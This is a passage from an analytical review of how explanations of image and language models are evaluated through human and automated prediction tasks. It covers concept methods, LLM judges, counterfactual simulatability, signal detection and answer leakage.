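On the huskies, people who had seen CRAFT explanations predicted the classifier's output correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM. On the leaves, Fel and colleagues report that CRAFT again beat every heatmap method, but it beat SmoothGrad by only about one point. If the groups were as large as in the original study, that difference is about half a standard error.

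They compared the new groups with the original baseline and heatmap groups, whose scores appear unchanged in the new results. Reusing the original groups saves money, which is one of the protocol's selling points, because each new method needs only its own participants. But the groups took part at different times, and the workers on an online platform may change in between.

The fox task was the reason for thinking that people needed to know "what" as well as "where". With CRAFT, people averaged 52%, below every heatmap method. With ACE they averaged 47%, 13 points below the baseline, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. The crops may have taught people what the two foxes look like, but someone who names every animal correctly will score only 50%, because the classifier is wrong on half the pictures. Adding "what" did not help people on this task, and Fel and colleagues accept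 that it needs more work.

### Recognising a concept is easier than predicting with it

Fel and colleagues also tested whether their concepts made sense to people. They showed participants five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and asked which was the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Non-experts were right 61% of the time for ordinary concepts and 67% for the finer ones that CRAFT had split off from them, and machine-learning experts did somewhat better. So people can find the concepts coherent, but this test didn't measure whether the concepts help anyone predict what the classifier will do.

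Some later work has used only this kind of test. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate explanations of the same class. A related test measured whether different people described a concept in similar words. Both tests are reasonable, since people can hardly use a concept they can't recognise. But neither would show whether an easily recognised concept had little influence on the classifier.

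*VisionLogic* (2025) kept the prediction task. Its participants, recruited through Prolific, had to pass a practice session on simple images before they could continue, then took a short quiz on the aim of the study. It compared its own explanations with those of ACE and CRAFT, and presented all three as boxes drawn on the pictures. Using the same format makes the comparison fairer, because no method gains from a more attractive display, but it also means that CRAFT's score with boxes isn't comparable with its earlier score with heatmaps.

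As of late 2026, no one seems to have run the obvious study, which would collect people's clarity ratings, their predictions after the explanations are removed, and the usual automatic scores for the same set of visual explanations. Colin and colleagues compared the predictions with the automatic scores, and designed their measure so that an explanation gets no credit for being liked. Adding a rating question to their protocol would take each participant a few seconds.

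### Language models in place of people

A cheaper version of the meta-predictor test replaces the participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025) did this for text classifiers. A language model reads examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts without explanations.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended this work and found two serious problems. One is that the language models, which they call simulators, depended little on the explanations. A simulator given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, still scored above 70% on several datasets.

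A score of 70% is high here because the classifier was wrong on half of the test items. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 50%, so to reach 70% it has to match the classifier's output on at least 40% of the mistakes. The simulator seems to get the same texts wrong as the classifier does, without having learned anything about it.

Explanations slightly helped three of the four simulators and made the fourth worse. The content of the explanations often made little difference. For a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry, while another showed words about professors and scholarship. On a set of three medical professions, both methods led to an average score of 71%. The gains were clearest on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder for the simulators to solve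 on their own.

*ConSim* had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues got around this with an explanation that only links Class_0 to the word "surgeon". The link reveals the label's meaning, so the simulator can classify the new texts by itself. This explanation outperformed every real concept method, although it was designed to contain no information about how the classifier makes its predictions.

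Hiding explanations during the test therefore stops them from revealing individual answers, but explanations seen earlier can still reveal what the labels mean. The leaf task may have a mild form of this problem. "Celastraceae" is as meaningless to most people as "Class_0", and a heatmap that draws attention to the veins may teach them to tell the leaf families apart. They would then predict an accurate classifier well whether or not it uses the veins. Including more of the classifier's mistakes would help show whether people had learned how the classifier behaves or only how to identify the leaves, and Poché and colleagues recommend this for automated tests. They also recommend adding an empty explanation like theirs to every comparison. In a human study, that would mean one more group of about 30 people, who could learn the two leaf families from labelled examples without seeing a heatmap.

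## Written explanations from language and vision-language models

Current vision-language models take in pictures and text and explain their answers in sentences. Where Stack-NMN displayed the label "Find" and a bright patch, a newer model might write that a shop must be open because its lights are on. A sentence can state a rule outright, which a heatmap can't, but it can also be fluent and false. Researchers have adapted the prediction test to written explanations, but mostly for models that read only text, and often with a second language model making the predictions instead of a person.

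### Predicting the answer to a changed input

A written explanation usually contains the model's answer, so researchers ask people to predict the model's answer to a changed question or picture instead. In this task, called counterfactual prediction, people first read the original question, the model's answer and its explanation. Counterfactual simulatability is how much the explanation improves their predictions.

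Write $x_i$ for the original input, $y_i$ for the model's answer, $e_i$ for its explanation and $x_i'$ for the changed input. If $M$ is the model and $P$ is the predictor, the gain over $N$ examples is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[P(x_i, y_i, e_i, x_i') = M(x_i')\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[P(x_i, y_i, x_i') = M(x_i')\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the prediction matches the model's output and 0 when it doesn't. Like the Utility score for heatmaps, it doesn't depend on the correct answer.

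In an invented example of the test, a photograph shows a shop with its lights on and an "Open" sign in the door. Asked whether the shop is open, the model answers "yes" and explains, "The lights are on inside." The researcher then edits the photograph to darken the windows but keep the sign, and asks the same question. Someone who hasn't read the explanation will probably look at the sign and predict "yes" again, while someone who has may predict "no". The explanation helped if the model now answers "no". But if the model was relying on the sign all along, it will answer "yes", and the explanation will have misled the person who believed it. If people correctly predict 60 out of 100 such answers without explanations and 70 with them, the gain is 10 percentage points.

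The result depends heavily on which edit the researcher makes. If the edit had removed a bicycle from the pavement, nearly everyone would have predicted "yes" with or without the explanation, and the measured gain would have been close to zero.

### Twenty-eight people and a robot

In their January 2026 study, Hong and Roth tested how much the choice of change matters. Three language models, given no images, answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying them afterwards.

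The study had two phases. In Phase 1, the predictor saw a starter question, the model's answer and a follow-up question. Phase 2 added the model's explanation of its first answer. Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier collected predictions only with the explanation shown, using follow-up questions written by language models. Hong and Roth kept model-written questions for comparison and added four controlled kinds of change, based on a philosopher's rules for cooperative conversation (say enough, be truthful, be relevant, be clear).

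The human part of the study covered only GPT-4's explanations. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models heavily. They had to predict a "robot's" answers, choosing yes or no even when they had no idea. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason for each prediction.

| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
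|---|---|---|---|
| Changed premise | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | the animal in question is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
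| **All** | | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

People's accuracy rose by two points after they saw the explanations. Each row covers 100 questions, so the gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the two phases are treated as separate samples of independent judgements, the gain is 0.8 standard errors. A paired test would be fairer because both phases used the same questions, but the gain would be significant only if fewer than about 60 of the 700 predictions had switched between right and wrong. No group took a second look without an explanation, so some of the gain could also come from thinking about the question twice.

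Meanwhile, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, more than a quarter of the scale. The study concludes that self-explanations help people anticipate the model, but for human participants the clear effect was on how sure they felt. The instructions may have contributed by giving participants who took them literally good reason to feel confident. They said that Phase 2 would show the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but the researchers had collected explanations of the starter answer.

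People did well in Phase 1 on the three smallest kinds of change, probably because they could assume the model would repeat its answer. Several participants wrote that the explanation agreed with what they had already guessed. When the premise changed, people were right only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, evidently because they expected the model to react to the new premise in a way that it didn't. The results for the model-written questions are puzzling, because the prompt had asked for follow-ups whose answers people could guess with confidence, yet they did barely better than chance.

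The written reasons show when an explanation was useful. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free school lunches to eligible pupils. A participant used this as a criterion for the follow-up question, reasoning that few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone away from a correct prediction.

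### What the model judges gained

Hong and Roth ran the same two phases with language models, called judges, as the predictors. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained about 30 points on average from step-by-step explanations and 32 from justifications. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, gained 15 and 16 points. These gains are much larger than the two points for people, but they measure something different.

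The judges could decline to guess, and the study counted this as a wrong prediction. Much of their gain came from declining less often. For example, when GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to questions with added context, step-by-step explanations raised its overall accuracy from 60% to 82%. But the share of questions it attempted rose from 67% to 95%, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted fell slightly, from 89% to 86%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, as people were told to do, its accuracy would have risen by about 8 points instead of 22.

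Even after this correction, the judge's results differ from people's on which questions explanations help with. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, the same judge would still have gained about 16 points, whereas people gained one. A researcher who used the judge to select questions for a human study could easily end up with a set on which people gain nothing.

Comparing the judge's predictions directly with people's is no more encouraging. On the questions that people also answered, the judge made the same prediction as they did 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guesses would agree half the time. If people are right about 61% of the time and a judge 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 57% of the questions. So a judge can predict the model well and still be a poor guide to what people would predict.

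The explanations did generally weaken the judges' tendency to assume that the model will repeat its first answer, an effect that would be valuable in people. The change was largest for model-written follow-ups when the first answer had been wrong, reaching about 30 points for some of GPT-4's explanations. The reported accuracies for people don't show whether explanations had the same effect on them.

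### Fluent sentences that predict little

A written explanation can be a rationale the model generates itself or a verbalised feature attribution. Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. An attribution method changes parts of the input, measures how the output responds, and ranks the parts by influence. Verbalising the result means writing it as a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-ranked sentences.

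This June study was also text-only and involved no human predictors. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers. The changed input was another question about the same passage, drawn at random, which gave 1,204 pairs of questions. Some of the questions had no answer in the text. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

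| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words, in a template | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

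A language model rewrote the evidence selected by the attribution method as one concise, readable sentence, without adding anything. The result read better than the stilted template but helped the judge's predictions far less. Hong and Roth conclude that fluency doesn't guarantee simulatability. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison changes more than fluency. Rewriting a passage as one short sentence can drop a name or a date that the template would have quoted in full, and that missing detail could explain why the rewritten version helped less.

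A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave similar results, with 17.9 points for Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning and 0.6 for its rewritten evidence. Showing the three most influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain for templates from 13.8 to 16.9 points, but extra words hardly helped.

The large advantage of step-by-step reasoning over later justifications is harder to interpret because the January study found no such advantage. The tasks may explain the difference. Reasoning about a passage often covers facts that come up in other questions about the same passage. In one example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage mentions no such office, only an Office of Western Medicine. The judge can then correctly predict that the model will decline to answer, but this information is more about the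 passage than about the model.

Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore remained when the explanation came from a different model. The remaining quarter may reflect something specific to Llama. The earlier studies of heatmaps and prototypes would have been easier to interpret with a similar control.

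Reasoning could also mislead the judge. In one passage, El Temür had supposedly poisoned Kusala after a banquet with Tugh Temür. The follow-up question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted that the model would answer "El Temür". After reading the reasoning about Kusala, it predicted that the model would decline to answer. The judge seems to have predicted a careful reader's response rather than the model's less careful one.

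### Training an agent to imitate the model

Prompting a judge is one way to automate the test. Another is to train a model for the job. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, trains an "agent" with the same architecture as the model it has to predict. One agent, $AM$, learns from inputs with explanations, and a second, $AM_O$, learns from the same inputs without them. Both try to reproduce $Y'$, the original model's outputs. On a shared test set $D$, the explanation's contribution is

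$$\text{Sim} = \mathrm{ACC}\big(AM(D), Y'\big) - \mathrm{ACC}\big(AM_O(D), Y'\big)$$

If the agent with explanations matches 88% of the model's outputs and the agent without them matches 85%, the gain is three percentage points. Subtracting the second score matters because an agent can learn a good deal about a model from its answers alone. In the actual comparison, Sun uses F1 instead of accuracy and trains a separate agent for each explanation method.

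The inputs were pairs of texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and the predictors were trained programs, so this experiment involved neither images nor people. The explanations were highlights in the text. Some marked single words, while others linked a word or phrase in one text to one in the other. Linked phrases helped the predictors most. Every method could highlight only as many words as the linked phrases contained, so that none could do better just by revealing more of the text.

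Unlike the participants in the meta-predictor test, the agents still received explanations for new items. Sun avoids written explanations here because they can give away the label. The choice of highlights can also give it away, although Sun argues that highlights add no new information to the text. If a method marks negative words whenever the model rejects a claim, the agent can learn to infer the verdict from the highlights.

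Sun uses the agent's gain to approximate how useful an explanation would be to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. But an agent trains on thousands of examples and can pick up patterns too faint for people to notice. The June study suggests that even two automatic tests can disagree. Hong and Roth trained small "student" models with and without explanations, and compared the gains with those of the prompted judge. Step-by-step reasoning did well on both tests. For the templates, the two sets of gains were weakly or negatively correlated, although each correlation used only six values.

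### When the predictor solves the task itself

The most serious problem with model judges, which Poché and colleagues found in September 2026, is that a judge can do the task itself and may not need the explanation. This was especially clear in their tests on film reviews. Language models asked to predict a classifier's labels gave the correct label nearly every time, whether or not they had seen explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so the models missed nearly all of its mistakes.

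The language model's score generally fell when the instructions explicitly told it to simulate the classifier. Three of the four language models made the same predictions on about 85% of items, so agreement between several judges may only show that they share the same knowledge of the task. Poché and colleagues say their results don't prove that the language models ignored the explanations.

The shortcut can underestimate or overestimate how much an explanation helps people. A judge that already knows the answer has little room to improve, so a useful explanation can look useless. A judge can also score highly because it shares the model's mistakes, including mistakes a person wouldn't make. The measured benefit also depends on which judge is used. In the January results, the weaker judge gained about twice as much as the stronger one from the same explanations.

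People can take this shortcut too. Someone who predicts that a vision-language model will answer "two" to a question about two dogs may have just counted the dogs. But people and models find different things easy, so the same item may test understanding in one and only general knowledge in the other. A vision-language model used as a judge would have the same advantage with pictures that the language models had with film reviews.

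Model judges are still useful for discarding explanations that add nothing, provided the comparison includes several judges, many of the model's mistakes, and an explanation taken from a different model. Finding out whether an explanation would help a person still requires a human study, which can be quite small if the judges have already narrowed down the candidates.

### Judging an answer without seeing the picture

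There is little human evidence on written explanations for image tasks. In the 2024 greyscale study, people could see the pictures and recognised about nine in ten wrong answers, with or without an explanation. A study by He and colleagues used a failure-prediction task with no changed input. LLaVA-1.5 saw the images, but participants saw only the question, the model's answer and its written explanation. They then judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure.

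The questions came from two datasets. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about photographs, and answering them requires some outside knowledge. VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about pictures they had taken on their phones. Each condition had 30 participants per dataset. Each person judged ten answers, five of them right, and gained or lost ten cents per judgement. A timer kept them from answering before they could have read the explanation.

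In one of the paper's examples, the model has to say what time of day a photograph shows. It answers "noon" and explains that there is a clock on a building and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. The right answer is afternoon. Someone who can see the photograph can read the clock, but someone who can't has only the model's explanation to judge by, and it sounds reasonable.

He and colleagues tried to warn participants with two scores. The first, visual fidelity, breaks the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and has GPT-4o check each one. In the example, half of the details pass, for a score of 0.50. The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the model's answer more than the alternatives. A separate language model gives a probability of 0.98 that the explanation implies "noon", 0.72 that it implies "afternoon" and almost nothing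 for the others, so the score is

$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01} \approx 0.57$$

The explanation omits the time shown on the clock, which would have ruled out the afternoon. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is a reason for the user to be suspicious.

On A-OKVQA, people who saw this product beside the explanation were 11.1 points more accurate than people who saw the explanation alone, and 15.4 points less likely to believe an incorrect answer. Showing either score on its own reduced such mistakes by only about 2 to 4 points. With 300 judgements per condition, a gain of 11.1 points is about 2.7 standard errors if the judgements are independent, or 2.0 if judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The analysis left out "unsure" responses, so the margin of error is somewhat wider than this, and the accuracy figures cover only the cases where people gave a definite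 answer.

The gain seems to come from the number itself. When He and colleagues gave the scores the wrong names, or just called them the AI's confidence, people did about as well as with the correct names. This comes close to testing Chandrasekaran and colleagues' idea of showing people an automatic failure predictor. The scores helped, but people can follow a warning number without understanding the model's reasoning.

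The number also reflects information that the model being judged didn't have. GPT-4o checked the explanation against the picture, and on A-OKVQA it was right 91% of the time, compared with 70% for LLaVA-1.5. Someone with access to GPT-4o could ask it the original question instead. But He and colleagues found that two smaller models gave similar results as checkers in automatic tests, so the method may not need a stronger model.

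LLaVA-1.5's own confidence, the probability it gave to the start of its answer, would have been a natural comparison for the user study. On A-OKVQA, this confidence differed from the model's actual accuracy by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the product of the two scores. On MMMU-Pro, a much harder set of exam-style questions, the product was closer, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.36 for confidence. The model's confidence might therefore be a useful guide for people on everyday photographs but a poor one on difficult material.

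Participants made better judgements when they could read which visual details had passed the check than when they saw only a fidelity score. Listing the alternatives that the explanation failed to rule out lowered their accuracy. This is probably because people can easily see that a failed detail casts doubt on the explanation, but have to work out what a list of other possible answers means.

The main study can't show whether the written explanations helped, because everyone saw one. In a smaller follow-up, people judged each answer three times, first by itself, then with the explanation, and finally with the scores added. At each stage, they were unsure less often and right more often. But they also had more time to think at each stage, and no comparison group judged the answer alone three times. The participants were American graduates who were native English speakers, and the study didn't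 specifically recruit blind people, who may be more practised at deciding when to trust a description.

Participants in the study read short justifications that LLaVA-1.5 wrote after it had answered. The study does not cover the long reasoning traces that newer models write before answering. These traces might give people more details to check, or just more reasons to believe the answer.

A study could test this with the shop example. One group would see the original photograph and the model's answer, a second would also read the model's reasoning, and a third would instead read another model's reasoning about the photograph. Everyone would then predict the model's answer for the edited version with the dark windows. If the second group did better than the first but no better than the third, people would have learned about the shop from the reasoning, but nothing specific to the model.

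## What the prediction tasks and rating scales measure

A person's score in these studies depends on the test as well as the explanation. The same heatmap can look useful or useless depending on how often the model is right, how much practice people get, and whether the heatmap stays on screen. The table compares the main human studies on these points.

| Study | What people saw | What they had to say | Base rate or chance level | Feedback | Explanation present at the test? |
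|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2018 | Attention maps for each step, plus module names for Stack-NMN | Right or wrong | 50% | None reported | Yes |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2018 | Confidence bars, attention maps or Grad-CAM | Right or wrong; or the exact answer | 58.29% for always saying "correct"; 31.43% for the favourite answer to each question | During practice in most groups, never at the test | Yes, in most explanation groups |
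| Alipour and colleagues, 2020 | Heatmaps, boxes, diagrams, descriptions | Right or wrong | Not stated | After every trial | Yes, in alternate blocks |
| Hase and Bansal, 2020 | Explanations of text and table classifiers | The output for a new or edited input | 50% | Outputs shown for the learning examples only | New inputs: no. Edited inputs: only the explanation of the original |
| Kim and colleagues, agreement task | One prediction with its heatmap or prototypes, no class names | Right or wrong | 50% | Score at the end | Yes |
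| Kim and colleagues, output prediction | Four heatmaps, mostly without class names | The model's choice | 25% | Score at the end | Yes |
| Colin and colleagues, 2022 | Heatmaps during training | Which of two outputs | 50% | Outputs shown for the training pictures only | No |
| Sieker and colleagues, 2024 | The answer, with or without a written explanation | Right or wrong, plus ability ratings | 50% | None reported | Yes |
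| Hong and Roth, January 2026 | A question, the answer and a written explanation | The answer to a changed question | 50% | None reported | Only the explanation of the original |

### Why two studies of VQA explanations disagree

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that explanations did not help people predict a VQA model's failures, but Alipour and colleagues found that they did. In both studies, people predicted whether the model would be right and could usually see the explanations as they did so, so something else must account for the disagreement.

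Practice is one possible reason for the difference. In the Vicki study, each worker saw a single question with 100 pictures, and many learned the model's habits from feedback alone. The 2020 study used thousands of different image-question pairs and left out yes-or-no and counting questions, which a model can often get right by repeating a common answer such as "no" or "1". People therefore had fewer habits to learn and more to gain from an explanation.

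The time per picture also differed greatly between studies. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, a failure-prediction task of 100 pictures took about ten minutes, or six seconds per picture, which is very little time to compare a heatmap with a photograph and a question. People in the 2020 study who saw an ordinary heatmap had up to 30 seconds per trial, and they had to rate each explanation before predicting.

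Vicki's heatmaps did contain information about its failures. The network that predicted failure from the question and image was 65% accurate, and its accuracy rose to 73.14% when the researchers replaced the image with the Grad-CAM heatmap. But the network was trained on far more examples than any worker saw, so the useful patterns may have been too subtle for a person to notice. The confidence bars were much less informative. A network trained on the top five confidence values was only 61.43% accurate, about three points better than always predicting success.

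The richer explanations in the 2020 study, some based on human annotations, are a less convincing reason, because the group that saw only an ordinary heatmap also beat the control group.

The two results may not conflict much, because both are statistically weak. Both would be consistent with a small benefit, mostly in cases where the model fails.

### What failure prediction mixes together

Suppose Stack-NMN is asked whether any spheres lie to the left of the small grey block, and its "Find" step highlights a different block. A viewer who works through the question themselves and finds the grey block can compare it with the highlighted one. They will predict a failure and probably be right, but they may have no idea why the model highlighted the wrong block or when it will do so again.

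A display that lets people check steps in this way has some value, but the checking works only for people who can answer the question themselves, and they need the model's help least. A high score on coloured blocks is therefore weak evidence of whether the same people could catch errors in a picture they can't interpret.

Kim and colleagues made this strategy difficult by hiding the class names. They argue that a comparison group without explanations would then have had no relevant information, so they compared people's performance with chance. Their argument is mostly true for telling right predictions from wrong ones, although a blurred photograph might make an error seem likelier. But that group would still have shown how many predictions people accept by default.

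People can also base their predictions on how hard the item looks. A small object in a crowded scene is difficult for both people and models, so someone who has never seen the model before can predict some of its failures. Alipour and colleagues report that people's confidence in their correct predictions rose with the model's confidence in its answers, and take this as a sign that people had formed a mental model of the system. But people and the model would both be more confident about a clear photograph with an easy question, even if people had learned nothing about the model.

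A comparison group that sees the same items without explanations removes much of this problem. A stricter test would use two models that disagree about the same picture and ask people which one is wrong. Both models answer the same question, so its difficulty gives no clue, and participants have to look for one in the displays. They could still solve the question themselves and look for a bad step, so the researcher would need questions that participants can't answer.

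### Accepting most answers

The simplest strategy is to assume that the model is usually right. How well this works depends on the base rate, $\pi$. Let $H$ be the share of the model's right answers that people accept, and $F$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. People are correct when they accept a right answer, which happens on a share $\pi H$ of all items, or reject a wrong one, which happens on a share $(1-\pi)(1-F)$. Their accuracy is therefore

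$$\text{accuracy} = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

In the agreement task with Grad-CAM on birds, Kim and colleagues found $H = 0.724$ and $F = 0.672$ with a base rate of 50%, so

$$0.5 \times 0.724 + 0.5 \times 0.328 = 0.526$$

If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have been

$$0.9 \times 0.724 + 0.1 \times 0.328 = 0.684$$

These people are no better at spotting errors when their accuracy is 68.4% than when it is 52.6%. Someone who ignored the heatmaps and accepted everything would score 90%. With these acceptance rates, people beat both "always accept" and "always reject" only if the model is right between about 48% and 54% of the time.

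The base rate can determine whether an explanation appears to help. For example, an explanation might make people more suspicious, so that they accept 75% of right answers instead of 80%, and 55% of wrong ones instead of 70%. If the model is right half the time, their prediction accuracy rises from 55% to 60%. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls from 75% to 72%. Alipour and colleagues don't state their model's accuracy, so readers can't assume that the overall gain they report would hold for a model that fails more or less often.

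### Separating discernment from trust

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones from how willing they are to accept an answer at all. It assumes that each answer gives a person some impression of correctness, and that they accept it if the impression is strong enough. Impressions of right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"), and the bias $c$ shows how far the person's cutoff lies from the midpoint between them:

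$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The Grad-CAM figures give

$$d' = 0.595 - 0.445 = 0.15, \qquad c = -0.52$$

A $d'$ of 0 means people can't tell right from wrong at all, and an unbiased person with a $d'$ of 1 would score 69% on a balanced test. Participants therefore had almost no ability to tell right from wrong, and the negative $c$ indicates a strong bias towards accepting.

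The low $d'$ was a bigger problem on this test than the bias Kim and colleagues emphasise. An unbiased person with the same $d'$ would have scored 53.0%, less than half a percentage point more than participants did. Telling people to be more sceptical would have made them reject more correct predictions as well as more wrong ones. When participants also saw three example photographs of the predicted species, $d'$ rose to about 0.63, although they became slightly more willing to accept predictions.

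By the same calculation, the two combinations of error maps that Ray and colleagues tested were about equally informative. $d'$ was 0.34 without an explanation and about 0.5 with either combination. One combination also made people less inclined to accept an answer, and they became much better at spotting failures but worse at recognising successes. The other improved both, which had made it look clearly superior.

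These values come from group averages, and averaging can make people look less discerning than they are. Suppose two people each have a $d'$ of 1. The more trusting one accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, while the more sceptical one accepts 31% and 7%. The averages are 62% and 38%, which give a $d'$ of only 0.62.

For Grad-CAM on birds, the distortion is probably small. Each person judged only five right and five wrong predictions, so chance alone would make individual acceptance rates vary by about 20 points. The reported standard deviations, 21.5 and 24.3 points, aren't much larger. But the Grad-CAM estimate is imprecise enough that the true $d'$ could be zero. The distortion could be larger for ProtoTree, where the standard deviations were about 34 points and the group averages give a $d'$ of 0.09.

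### What answer prediction rules out

When people have to name the model's exact answer, they can't just accept everything. The correct answer to the question earns a point only when the model also gives it. To score on the model's failures, a person has to predict the particular mistake, such as "white" for a green umbrella. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on failures separately. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who knows nothing about it but answers every question correctly will score 80% overall and 0% on its failures.

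This advantage disappears when there are only two possible outputs. In Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf task, someone who recognises a wolf and expects the classifier to be wrong can only answer "husky". Naming the output then takes no more knowledge than predicting failure, whereas it takes far more with Vicki's 1,000 possible answers.

People can also predict a model's answers without understanding it by memorising its most common answer to each question. They may predict a mistake because they make it themselves, for example when a blurred dog looks like a cat. The display may also reveal the output, as when it shows a heatmap for each of four answers and the brightest is the one for the model's choice.

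Even a high score without these shortcuts doesn't necessarily mean someone understands how a model works. A person may learn that Vicki names the background colour without knowing what in the network causes this. Knowing the pattern is enough for many practical purposes, but it isn't an understanding of the model's reasoning, which most clarity questions ask about.

### What a changed input adds

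Counterfactual prediction makes it harder to copy an answer from the explanation, because the explanation is for the original input and participants predict the output for an altered one. In one of Hase and Bansal's items, a classifier labelled a film review as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." They then replaced a few words, so that the film "mostly just bothers" but still had its funny moment. A reader would probably call the new review negative. LIME's explanation of the original gave "funny" and "moment" much more weight than "sucks", which suggested that the classifier would still label the review positive, and it did. Three of six participants predicted this before seeing an explanation from LIME or from a prototype method, and five of six did afterwards.

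This is only one item, chosen as a success, but it is a good example of what the test should reward. The explanation gave information about the classifier that a sensible reading of the review didn't.

People can still score well by assuming that a small edit won't change the output, as participants in the January 2026 study by Hong and Roth probably did. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing edits that changed the classifier's output half the time. They also made sure that half of the original predictions were wrong, so that answering with the true label didn't help.

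Sometimes an explanation gives no useful information about the new input. Anchor, another method in the 2020 tests, explains a prediction with a rule that holds while certain words are present. For one review, the rule depended on the word "bittersweet", and the edit had removed that word. After seeing explanations from the various methods, people got only 7 of 13 predictions about this item right.

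*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats an input as "unsimulatable" when a person can't infer the model's output from the explanation. It scores explanations on precision, which is whether people's inferences match the model's behaviour, and generality, which is how widely the explanation applies to other inputs. Hase and Bansal instead required a prediction every time, because otherwise a narrow rule could get an excellent score on the few inputs it covers, although forced guesses add noise.

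With these controls in place, Hase and Bansal found few clear benefits. They tested 32 undergraduates on five explanation methods and collected over 2,100 predictions. LIME raised their accuracy on tabular data by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8, and the prototype method raised their counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. No other result was significant. Because the study made 20 overlapping comparisons, one of these two results could well be due to chance.

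### Answer leakage

An explanation leaks when it lets people work out the model's output without understanding anything else about the model. In answer prediction, people can score 100% by copying the leaked answer. In failure prediction, they can compare the leaked answer with the picture, as participants in the greyscale experiment could, so the task becomes checking whether the answer is correct.

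Hase and Bansal criticized three earlier studies, including the Vicki study, for testing people on the same items that had been explained to them. In the Vicki study, the explanations probably gave away little, because none of the displays showed the answer.

The two usual controls are to remove the output from the display, or to explain some items and test people on others. The second requires people to remember what they learned. Hase and Bansal's participants couldn't look back at the examples during the test, and some said they had trouble retaining what they had noticed. Colin and colleagues later let their participants look back at the examples.

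Neither control works well when the written reason is for the same item being tested. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore correct for leakage afterward. One of their questions is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The model's answer is "exhaustion", and its explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. This almost repeats the answer, but it also gives a reason. Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking a fault in itself, and they estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another.

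Their method uses a trained language model in place of a person. It first predicts each output from the explanation alone, and if it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. For each item $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the language model predicts the output correctly from the input and explanation together, and 0 if not. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. The score averages the gains separately for the $n_0$ items that don't leak and the $n_1$ items that do, then gives both groups equal weight:

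$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{not leaking}}(a_i-b_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}}(a_i-b_i)\right]$$

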